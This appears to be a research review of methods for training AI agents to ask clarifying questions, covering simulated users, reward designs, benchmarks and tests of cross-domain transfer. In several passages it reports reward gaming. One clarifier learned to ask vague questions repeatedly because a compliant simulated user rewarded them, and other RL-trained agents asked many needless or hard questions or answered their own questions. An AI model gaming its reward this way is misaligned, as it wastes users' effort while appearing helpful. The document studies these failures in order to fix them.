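In a test with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens, the method scored higher than five other methods, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in those kitchens, while four of the other methods had. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with strangers in unfamiliar layouts, at least within one game. But both players already know that they have to make and deliver soup, so the agent only has to adapt to how people work, which is one part of finding out what they want.

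Woodward and colleagues' assistants had learned some conventions. In the experiment where the assistants followed the principal, pairs tended to open with the same move every time, but the move differed between training runs. The assistants had also learned something that worked with people, since the ten participants scored higher with them. AssistanceZero generalized further, helping new people build houses it had never seen. But its goals were all houses from one collection, and it never had to work in another kind of world. Neither study tested whether practice in one domain helps an agent learn more quickly what people want in another.

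A convention can still be useful if the partner stays the same. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes earlier work by Shih and colleagues, who split an agent's behaviour into a part for the task and a part for the partner, and found that the partner part carried over to new tasks. An assistant that has learned how Alice gives hints in the kitchen might understand her hints about her taxes, but it would have to learn her neighbour's hints from scratch.

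### When the simulated person is unrealistic

A poor model of a person can make an agent misread her goal, as in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example with the blocks. It can also make the agent act too soon. Suppose lemons and plums are equally likely, and the training partner steps towards the right fruit 95% of the time. After one step towards a lemon, the agent is 95% sure and starts picking lemons. If real people step towards the right fruit only 70% of the time, the agent will be wrong in 30% of games. With an accurate model of people, it could have watched three steps and followed the majority, which would be wrong about 22% of the time if the steps were independent.

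Waiting too long is also a mistake. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer people's goals as they act, describes this trade-off in a block-building task, where a helper that commits to the wrong goal may have to undo its work, but one that waits too long can save little effort because less of the task is left. A helper with a wrong model of people will misjudge when to start.

The problem often shows up as a lower score with real people than in simulation. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a range of imperfect partners, then tested them in Overcooked with 40 people. Scores were generally lower with people than with other programs, partly because participants differed in how well they knew the game. The study also counted collisions between the agent and the person, which can reveal poor coordination that the total score doesn't show.

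The clearest evidence that the choice of simulated user matters comes from chatbots. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a model prompted to act like a person. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages real people had sent to chatbots. The assistant never saw the user's underlying aim, but the models that scored the assistant did.

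Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but when 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this one to the untrained version 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58% of the time. Role-playing models are too cooperative and write tidy, predictable messages, while real users phrase things confusingly, leave things out and get annoyed. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned one did.

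Suh and colleagues also found that testing the assistant with a simulated user it wasn't trained with can reveal the problem before people are involved. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other assistant scored 82.5, although their scores had been almost equal with the role-playing user. In a related comparison, the gap widened as conversations went on.

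Suh and colleagues caution that a simulated user must remain realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training. The fine-tuned user learned from real conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. If those models seldom asked for clarification, the conversations contain few examples of people answering such questions, so the simulated user may be least realistic when an assistant starts asking them.

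## Training language models to ask

In RLHF, raters usually read a conversation up to a certain point and rank several possible next replies. This puts questions at a disadvantage, because a question only helps once the user has answered it, while a confident guess can look complete immediately.

Suppose a user types "Write a leaving speech for my boss". The user wants something for the boss to read out, but the request could also mean a speech in the boss's honour. The conversation could go in two ways:

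- The model writes a warm tribute. The user explains that the boss will be giving the speech, and the model writes a new one.
- The model asks who will be giving the speech. The user says it's the boss, and the model writes it.

A rater who judges each reply separately might give the tribute 7 out of 10, the question 3 and the right speech 9. A rater who scores the whole conversation might instead give 10 points for the right speech, then subtract 1 for each extra message the user has to send and 3 for each speech they read but can't use.

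| | Model guesses | Model asks |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the first reply | 7 | 3 |
| Both ratings added up | 16 | 12 |
| Score for the whole conversation | 6 | 9 |

Adding up the ratings doesn't help, because the rater gives credit for the tribute even though it was useless. Scoring the whole conversation doesn't always favour asking. A correct guess would have scored 10, so a model that is more than 75% sure should guess, much as it would under the value-of-information rule.

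*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two language model replies to a user who wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was complete code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other was a question about the user's requirements. The code got a higher automated helpfulness rating. Both replies scored zero on a test of correctness, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored far higher once the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and scored the result.

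This shows that the effect can happen, but not how much it contributes to models presuming to know what users mean. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) only "speculate" that ratings of single replies are the cause.

### Early methods

The GPT-3 model from *Assistance with large language models*, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained in 2022, handled the whole exchange itself.

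*Tell Me More!* (2024) added an explicit account of what the user wants. It trained Mistral-Interact on constructed conversations that begin by identifying what a request leaves open. The model recovered over 70% of the most important missing details, about as many as GPT-4, and then summarised the user's intentions. It needed an average of about 4.5 rounds of conversation, more than any other open model in the comparison.

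*STaR-GATE* (2024) trained a model on those of its own conversations that ended well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, object that this method doesn't grade individual questions. If a conversation succeeds after one useful question and two pointless ones, the model learns to imitate all three.

Zhang, Knox and Choi developed a new way to compare clarifying questions with direct answers when training a model. They took factual questions to which different people had given different correct answers, and simulated one user for each answer. They scored a direct answer by the share of users it satisfied, and a clarifying question by the share who got the right answer after replying to it. If three of five users mean American football and two mean soccer, an answer about American football scores 60%, while a question that leads all five to the right answer scores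 100%. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Compared with training on single-turn preferences, training on these comparisons improved a combined measure of finding the right answers by 4 to 5%. It also made the model's decisions about when to ask 3% more accurate.

### Scoring a reply by where the conversation leads

CollabLLM applies this idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these simulated conversations. The score has three parts:

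- It rises with the quality of the result, such as whether code passes its tests.
- It rises with a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.
- It falls by up to 1 as the conversation gets longer.

Wu and colleagues built the tasks from 100 online articles, 600 coding problems and 200 hard maths problems. Each task needed a reference solution but no human ratings. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and was given the user's goal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in several ways, and compared the trained versions with the untrained model and with one prompted to ask questions.

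One method uses preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same message, and trains the model to make the higher-scoring reply more likely. Researchers can collect the pairs in advance or keep making new ones from the model's latest replies.

| Method | Similarity to the target article | Code that passes | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
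| Supervised examples | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Pairs collected in advance | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Pairs made during training | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% relative improvement in task performance over the prompted model. On coding, this meant a rise from 11.0% to 13.0%. Interactivity ratings rose more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the writing task, but the training reward already included a rating of this kind.

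They also had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. This is more encouraging than Suh and colleagues' study, in which people liked an assistant no better after it was trained with a model playing the user. CollabLLM was also trained with a model playing the user, so this kind of training can evidently help. Some people still complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

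### Charging for the user's effort

CollabLLM penalises long conversations, but a short question can still take a lot of work to answer. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, describe a method called PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalisation, that takes this effort into account. It adds these amounts to the score for completing the task:

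- The agent gains 0.05 if every question was easy, meaning that the answer was in the full version of the user's request.
- It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer.
- It loses 0.5 for each question that would make the user do extra work, such as reading through code.
- It gains 0.05 for following the user's preferences about communication, such as asking questions only at the start, and loses points for violating them.

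An agent that earns 0.8 for its work, asks one easy question and follows the user's preferences would receive a reward of 0.9. If the question required the user to debug the program, the reward would be 0.35.

Sun and colleagues used a language model to make precise tasks vague. GPT-5-Nano played the user and could see the precise version. The agent was a model with 36 billion parameters, and it practised finding the parts of a program that need changing and researching difficult questions. This table gives results for vague programming tasks, out of 100:

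| Model | Finding the right functions | Low effort for the user | Following preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| The agent before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained with the full reward | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| Trained without the effort terms | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |

Rewarding task success alone made the agent good at finding functions, and the other rewards mainly changed how it treated the user. Without the effort terms in the reward, it asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible to answer. Letting the untrained agent ask questions didn't improve its work.

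Sun and colleagues' trained agent scores an average of 16.7 points higher than it did before training, and 21.6 points higher than GPT-5. They incorrectly describe the 16.7 points as the average improvement over strong models including GPT-5. Most of the gap with GPT-5 comes from the two measures of interaction, which follow the same rules as the reward used to train their agent, while GPT-5 had no training on those rules.

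The researchers also recruited 33 people with programming experience to rate the agents on 100 tasks. The trained agent scored 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people thought it asked about the right number in 79%. But it solved only 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before training and 85% for GPT-5, so people seem to have liked its communication more than its programming. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other two, despite the penalty, partly because the simulated user misjudged what real people find difficult.

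### Rewarding what the answer reveals

Success at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped. Two methods from 2026 therefore measure how much information each user reply gives the model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, from June, adds a small model called a clarifier to a customer-service agent. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as an order database, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward depends on how likely it finds a written statement of the customer's true goal:

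reward = average log-probability of the goal's words after the question and reply − the same average before them

In one example, a customer wants to exchange her sneakers for a larger, grey pair using a gift card. If the clarifier asks whether she still wants the grey pair, the average moves from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she mentions the gift card and the average rises to −2.62, a reward of 0.65. That makes each word of the goal about 1.9 times as likely on average. A pointless question can earn less than not asking, which earns exactly 0.

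The training data came from 500 simulated retail conversations, which provided 2,676 points where the clarifier could ask a question. Each needed a statement of the true goal. A language model, playing a strict user, answered the questions. The table shows results on 115 new retail tasks with one fixed agent.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Questions per task, retail and airline |
|---|---|---|
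| None | 16.5% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 1.3 |

The gain of 1.8 percentage points is about two tasks. Better questions couldn't have helped much more, since the agent completed only 20% of the tasks even when the customer explained everything at the start. The clearer benefit is that the clarifier asked far fewer questions. Across five agents and two kinds of customer service, the paper reports an average improvement of 3.7 points, though the individual results in its table average 3.4. Most of the improvement came from airline tasks, which the clarifier hadn't trained on.

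The clarifier can also ask too late, because it only acts after the agent has used a tool. In one case, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600 but didn't say clearly whether the limit applied to the upgrade or the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked about the limit.

### How CIGAsk calculates its reward

CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng published in September 2026, trains one model both to ask and to answer. Its main reward is the accuracy of the final answer. For each question, it adds a term called counterfactual information gain:

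gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

A copy of the model that doesn't change during training computes both probabilities. Both versions contain the question, and one leaves out only the user's reply, so the gain measures what the user contributed.

In one of their examples, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", and the company's accounts list different amounts for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the correct answer is 73,260. Suppose the frozen model gives that answer a probability of 20%.

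1. The model asks which period the user means, and the user says "as of December 31, 2019".
2. With that reply added, the frozen model gives the correct answer a probability of, say, 80%.
3. The gain is ln(0.8) − ln(0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.
4. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.42.

If the model had asked for "more context", the user would have repeated the request. The probability would have stayed near 20%, and the question would have scored about 0.

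The model can't learn to ask from the gain if it never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus of 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

| What the model does with the ambiguous request | Accuracy | Gain × 0.3 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
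| Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Answers wrongly without asking | 0 | – | −0.3 |
| Answers correctly without asking, by luck | 1 | – | −0.3 |

Asking instead of answering raises the bonus by 0.6 on an ambiguous request but lowers it by only 0.3 on a clear one. The model makes five attempts at each request and learns from how they compare. Accuracy and the bonus apply to all the text the model wrote in an attempt, while the gain applies only to the question that produced it.

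To use this method, developers need correct answers and labels that say which requests are ambiguous. The main dataset, PACIFIC, has about 15,000 training questions about financial documents. GPT-4o played the user and knew what each question meant. Li, Wu and Meng compared CIGAsk with other ways of using the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Answer accuracy (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
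|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and the gain made its questions more useful. But only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so asking for clarification on 26% of the clear ones produces many unnecessary questions. Out of 1,000 requests, CIGAsk would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be unnecessary. The results depend heavily on the base model. When Li, Wu and Meng trained Gemma-2-9B in the same way, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous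 requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

CIGAsk also scored higher than the published results of two earlier training methods, ACT and SGP, even with the same base models. But the tests weren't identical, and each CIGAsk result comes from a single training run.

The June clarifier scores questions with the model being trained, while CIGAsk uses a frozen copy. Li, Wu and Meng found that when the model being trained supplied the probabilities, accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. They argue that the scoring standard shifts as the model learns. The June clarifier's reward still rose steadily, so a frozen scorer may not be necessary in every design.

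### Open-ended requests

Neither kind of information gain works without a known answer or goal, and a request like "Recommend some coffee shops" doesn't have one. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, a paper from August, use disagreement between language models to decide which requests need a question. They create training examples in this way:

1. Five different models answer the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning.
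2. If the entropy of the groups is at least 0.45, this counts as a vote to ask.
3. Another model reads the request and judges whether something essential is missing. If it disagrees with the vote, a further model decides.
4. For requests that need clarification, a model writes three questions about different missing details and simulates the user's replies.
5. The five models answer again after each reply, and the question that reduces their disagreement the most becomes the training example.

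If four of five models agree, the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50, so one different answer is enough for a vote to ask. That could be far too sensitive for questions about coffee shops, where five good answers might all be different. The models could also agree because they share a wrong assumption. Yang and colleagues recognise both problems, so they added a separate judgement of the request.

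CLAIM trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 examples made this way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model decided correctly whether to ask on 81.9% of one test set, 87.0% of another and 65.2% of a third. ClariLM, an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples, scored 81.3%, 89.7% and 64.2%. CLAIM therefore reached similar accuracy with about a twelfth as many examples. However, 65.2% is low for a yes-or-no decision, and the method covers only the first reply, so the trained model never has to use the answer it gets.

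Among models trained only by imitation, choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement raised the share of questions about the right missing detail from 43.1% to 55.2% on the first test set.

### Comparing the training methods

Prompting takes the least work because it needs no training data, but it can easily make a model ask too much or at the wrong times. On PACIFIC, the model that had to ask every time did worse than the one that never asked. When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones. One user of Wu and colleagues' prompted assistant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

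Supervised training teaches a model to imitate good conversations, so the results depend on the examples. After training on about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, Li, Wu and Meng's model never asked a clarifying question on PACIFIC. They intended this training only as preparation for reinforcement learning, so the result isn't a fair test of how well supervised training can work. Yang and colleagues' model made the right decision on 79.6% of their first test set after supervised training alone, and reinforcement learning then added only about two percentage points.

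Preference pairs show the model a worse reply as well as a better one. But if a rater looks only at the next reply, the pairs will favour confident guesses, as with the leaving speech. Pairs collected in advance may also become less useful as the model starts making different mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, making new pairs during training gave slightly better results on all three tasks.

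A model trained with reinforcement learning may find ways to earn rewards without becoming more helpful. Sun and colleagues' agent asked too much when its reward didn't include the user's effort. Without the ambiguity bonus, CIGAsk more often wrote a question and then answered it itself, or just restated the request. Reinforcement learning also isn't always the most effective method. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PPO did best on writing and code, but worse on maths than training on either kind of preference pair.

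### Simulated users that always know the answer

A cooperative simulated user can teach an agent to ask bad questions. In early experiments for the June clarifier, the simulated customer answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The clarifier soon learned to ask vague questions like this repeatedly because they earned high rewards. The researchers then instructed the simulated customer to answer such questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and to give details only in response to specific questions.

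CIGAsk uses a similar rule. Its simulated user may reveal only the detail the model asked about, in fewer than 20 words and without any figures from the accounts. This makes it harder to get a reward for a lazy question, but it could teach a model to avoid open questions that real people would answer well.

An unreliable simulated user is a different problem, because a good question earns little reward if the reply is wrong. Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with two smaller models and checked eight replies from each. All eight of the larger model's replies matched the user's intended meaning, and CIGAsk's accuracy was 0.783, almost as high as with GPT-4o. Only one of the smaller model's replies matched, and accuracy fell to 0.677. In one case, the smaller model answered "research and development" when the user meant general and administrative costs.

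The simulated users in these methods can see the full request or goal, so even an accurate one is unlike the first-time buyer of hiking boots who has no view about lug depth. PPP partly addresses this by penalising questions the user can't answer, but its simulated user still knows everything in the original request. The human study had the same limitation, since participants could see the full problem description and a correct solution. Even so, some reported that the agent got stuck in a loop when details were unavailable.

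Training could include users who know only part of what they want, change their minds, or give a wrong answer and correct it later. The agent would then have to learn when to offer examples, make a reversible choice or stop asking. Li, Wu and Meng say their method still needs testing with more varied and less reliable replies, including those from real people.

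## Testing whether the skill carries over to new domains

Suppose a household robot has learned to ask Alice good questions about pies. A tester could find out whether it has learned anything more general by changing one thing at a time. These changes run roughly from the weakest test to the strongest:

| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Alice's neighbour wants a pie | The robot can find out preferences and hasn't just memorised Alice's |
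| The task | Alice wants soup | It can find the gaps in cooking requests it never practised |
| The domain | Alice wants help with her tax return | It can find the gaps in work nobody trained it to help with |
| The stakes | A guest has a dangerous milk allergy | It considers how bad a mistake would be as well as how unsure it is |
| The people | A real person replaces the simulated user | Its skill doesn't depend on how a program answers questions |

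Only the test in a new domain directly measures domain-general helpfulness, but a robot that passed it could still fail the tests below it. For example, it might ask sensible questions about tax but treat a missed deadline as no worse than a rounding error. The hardest test would combine the changes by having real people bring the robot unfamiliar work with serious consequences.

Domains can also be more or less new. Banking is close to finance but far from baking pies. A language model has usually read about tax before anyone trains it to ask questions, so tax is new only in that the model hasn't practised helping people with it. That suits the hypothesis, which is about agents with equal knowledge.

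### Measuring when an agent asks

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 requests in its home domain, 40 of them ambiguous, and then 100 in a new domain with the same mix.

| | Home domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the 40 ambiguous requests | 30 | 10 |
| Questions about the 60 clear requests | 12 | 2 |
| Recall (share of ambiguous requests it asks about) | 75% | 25% |
| Precision (share of its questions that were needed) | 71% | 83% |
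| Accuracy (share of all 100 decisions that were right) | 78% | 68% |
| F1 (combines recall and precision) | 0.73 | 0.38 |

In the new domain, the agent guessed instead of asking on 30 of the 40 ambiguous requests, yet its precision improved, so precision alone is misleading. Recall alone can mislead too, because an agent that asked every time would score 100%. Accuracy understates the decline, because an agent that never asked would still score 60%.

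Precision also changes with the mix of ambiguous and clear requests. Suppose only 10 of the 100 requests in the new domain were ambiguous, and the agent behaved as it did in the original domain, asking about 75% of ambiguous requests and 20% of clear ones. Its precision would fall from 71% to 29%, because it would receive many more clear requests and so ask more needless questions. When two domains have different mixes, it is safer to compare recall and the share of clear requests that prompt a question.

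These measures cover only the decision to ask. An agent can ask at the right moment and still choose a useless question or ignore the answer, so a tester should also score the finished work. The tester can then compare that score with the same agent's scores when it can't ask and when it has all the information from the start. If the agent scores 60 without asking, 80 with full information and 65 after asking its own questions, asking achieved a quarter of the possible improvement.

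### Untrained models differ from domain to domain

*Personalized Reasoning* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of score to study just-in-time personalisation, in which a model has to find out how a new user wants a problem explained. One user might want plain language and reassurance, and another technical terms. Its method, PrefDisco, adds such preferences to problems from existing benchmarks. The study used 100 invented users and 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks, which covered maths, logic, science, medicine, general knowledge and social situations. Each problem was paired with ten users, making 10,000 scenarios.

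The study tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model had up to five turns of conversation with a simulated user, who answered accurately but volunteered nothing. Models asked 1.42 questions on average according to the paper's introduction, or 1.48 according to its results. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), the answers a model gave after asking questions suited users less well than its generic answers.

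Results differed by domain. On a scale where 0 is the generic answer and 100 is the answer with full information, the 21 models' scores average about 0 on the logic benchmark LogiQA, 2 on the maths benchmark MATH and 10 on SocialIQA, which is about social situations. The average is higher, about 12, on AIME, a maths competition, although Li and colleagues say that SocialIQA benefited most. So the models weren't simply better at social questions than at maths.

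Accuracy shows a clearer pattern. It fell overall from 65.2% for generic answers to 60.1% after questioning, with a 12.1% drop on AIME and a 5.4% rise on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Most of the overall loss also occurred when models were given all the preferences from the start, so adapting to the user was evidently harder for them than holding the conversation.

Asking more questions was associated with better results overall, but differences between domains remained. When the researchers made models ask two, four or eight questions, more questions still led to worse results on MATH and a materials science benchmark, and to better results on the two benchmarks about everyday and social reasoning. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that heavy training on maths problems limits models to a few ways of reasoning, which would make it hard for them to explain a solution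 without calculus, for example. Language models also generated the users, the preferences and the scoring rules, and human annotators agreed only moderately about which preferences mattered for a problem.

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *InfoQuest*, built a test that makes it hard to succeed by memorising what a request usually means. Each of its 500 opening messages could plausibly come from two different people, and the benchmark includes a scenario for each of them. The agent has ten turns to uncover five facts about the person's situation, such as a budget that limits what equipment they can buy. The simulated user reveals at most one fact per message.

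None of the eight mid-sized models that de Oliveira and colleagues tested came close to the maximum score. The most common failure was giving a long list of generic advice instead of asking a question. The researchers doubt that larger models would seek information any better unless trained to, but they didn't test any. They also hadn't yet compared the automated judge's decisions with people's.

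Agents that use tools are uneven too, as the fuller results of Matsnev's shopping and household tests show:

| Model | Recall, shopping | Precision, shopping | Recall, household | Precision, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5% | 26.7% | 48.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70.0% | 54.7% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
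| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.5% | 24.5% | 72.9% | 71.4% |

GLM-4.7 caught the most incomplete requests in shopping but the second fewest in the household domain, so a developer who chose a model by its shopping results would have chosen badly for household tasks. Half the tasks were incomplete, so asking at random would give a precision of about 50%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B had lower precision than that in shopping.

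The missing details may have been easier to notice in the household tasks. Matsnev removed either the object or the destination from those, which left instructions like "put a mug somewhere". In shopping, he removed words such as "black" or "leather", and what remained still read like an ordinary request. If this explains the difference, the distance between domains depends partly on how noticeable the missing details are, and a new domain could be an easier test than a familiar one if its missing details are more obvious.

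*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether coding agents notice a gap, ask about it and use the answer. GPT-4o reduced each of 500 detailed reports of software problems to a vague summary. Agents that interacted with a simulated user who had the full report did up to 74% better than agents that couldn't. But agents often failed to notice that anything was missing. *On the Quest of User-Effective AI Agents* (Zhou, 2026), a talk about this and related studies, gives miss rates of 97% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57% for a 70B Llama model and 31% for a DeepSeek model. These models are now old, and those that asked more often also asked about many complete reports. The results still show that an agent can use answers well without reliably recognizing when it needs one.

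### Trained agents with new users

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a trained agent can help people it hasn't met. The agent uses text commands to make breakfast in a simulated home. The test includes eight tasks, such as preparing an omelette, and 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as wanting oat milk or having coffee before food, and five or six of them usually apply to a given task.

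The agent practised with 12 of the users, learning from a copy of the model that could see their preferences, and was then tested on the other four as well. The table gives the share of preferences each agent satisfied:

| Agent | Users from training | New users | Questions per task, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
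| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

The trained agent did almost as well with new users as with familiar ones. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the training data didn't identify users, so the agent had little opportunity to memorise them. The new users also wanted the same eight breakfasts, and the new kitchens contained objects from the same stock.

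The trained agent asked four or five more questions than there were relevant preferences, because its training didn't penalise questions. Even the agent that knew every preference satisfied only about two thirds of them, because it made mistakes such as toasting the bread but forgetting the butter. A low score on finished work can therefore reflect mistakes in carrying out the task as well as poor questions.

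PPP, the method that penalizes an agent for the user's effort, was also tested on new users. According to Zhou, the evaluation included eight preferences that the agent had not seen in training. Because these were all about how to talk to the user, the test gives little evidence of whether the agent can find out what work the user wants done.

### Trained agents in new domains

Few papers on training agents to ask report results outside the training domain. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) fine-tuned small models to recognise ambiguous questions in a conversation and ask about them. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a method called DialogGRPO to train a 27-billion-parameter model on requests to a commercial assistant. Such results also exist for CIGAsk and for the customer-service clarifier that learned from information gain.

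| Method | Training material | New material | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Conversations about Wikipedia, cloud software, finance and government | Banking and telecoms | 92.6% and 90.2%, compared with 92.4% at home | Short |
| Customer-service clarifier | Retail | Airline | Larger improvement than in retail | Short |
| DialogGRPO | Everyday requests of many kinds | Task-oriented dialogues (MultiWOZ 2.4) and ambiguous factual questions (AmbigQA) | Reported to transfer without further training | Moderate |
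| CIGAsk | Questions about company accounts | General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA and NQ Open) | Asked about 5.6% and 9.4% of questions | Long, but mostly a test of restraint |

The banking and telecoms results are the clearest evidence that a model can apply what it learned to a new subject. He et al. trained the model on about 3,500 examples. In a typical ambiguous case, an assistant has described two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card". The training data also included questions that only sound ambiguous. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has already said they work in the Northeast division. Models trained without these examples were much less accurate on borderline cases. To handle such cases, a model has to check whether the conversation already contains the answer, which it can do in any subject.

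But the new domains were close to the old ones. Banking overlaps with finance, and telecoms has a lot in common with cloud software. The kind of gap was also the same, since the user always meant one of several things mentioned in the conversation or a document. This training wouldn't teach a model to ask about something nobody has mentioned, such as whether a user filing a tax return has income from abroad.

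Zhang and colleagues trained their model to ask about details missing from a request. They started with 4,930 complete requests from real users and removed information in stages. For example, one version of "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" leaves out the purpose, and another says only "Help me work on this article". The trained model asked for missing information on over 88% of vague requests without asking too many questions about complete ones.

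DialogGRPO's new tests differ from its training more in format than in subject. The training requests included factual queries, recommendations, practical tasks, writing and analysis. MultiWOZ covers tasks like booking hotels and trains, which people presumably also ask a general assistant about. The transfer is still useful to a developer, but an agent could achieve it without learning to handle unfamiliar kinds of work.

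The general-knowledge questions used to test CIGAsk came from a much more distant domain, but they were mostly clear, so the test couldn't show whether CIGAsk catches ambiguous ones there. Li, Wu and Meng used them to check that training hadn't made the model ask all the time or forget how to answer. It passed, with slightly higher accuracy than the original model on both sets. But an agent that had stopped asking outside finance would look similar, like the invented agent that asked only twice about 60 clear requests. They also describe CIGAsk as transferring to two other collections of ambiguous questions, but they trained a new model on each. This shows that the training method works on different collections, but it doesn't test whether an agent can carry its skill from one to another.

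None of these results shows whether the skill carries over when the stakes change. ADAPT gives every preference equal weight, and CIGAsk's penalty for failing to ask is the same however serious the mistake would be. A tester could ask an agent to delete old files, both when a backup exists and when none does, and attribute any change in how often it asks questions to the stakes. The coding agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* hardly responded to the stakes.

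### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Its comparison of how often Claude asked questions and how often people interrupted it, which MarketNews reproduces, covers 500,000 of the Claude Code sessions. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. Both happened more often as goals became more complex, but Claude's questions increased faster.

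That is encouraging, because a complex goal usually leaves more details unspecified. But Anthropic's figures can't show whether Claude asked at the right times, since nobody labelled which turns needed a question. Claude could have asked in 16.4% of turns and still missed most of the important gaps.

Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify vague requests, so about half clearly concerned what the user wanted. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context. Claude might have asked for some of that context first, though in other cases it may have had no way to know it was missing.

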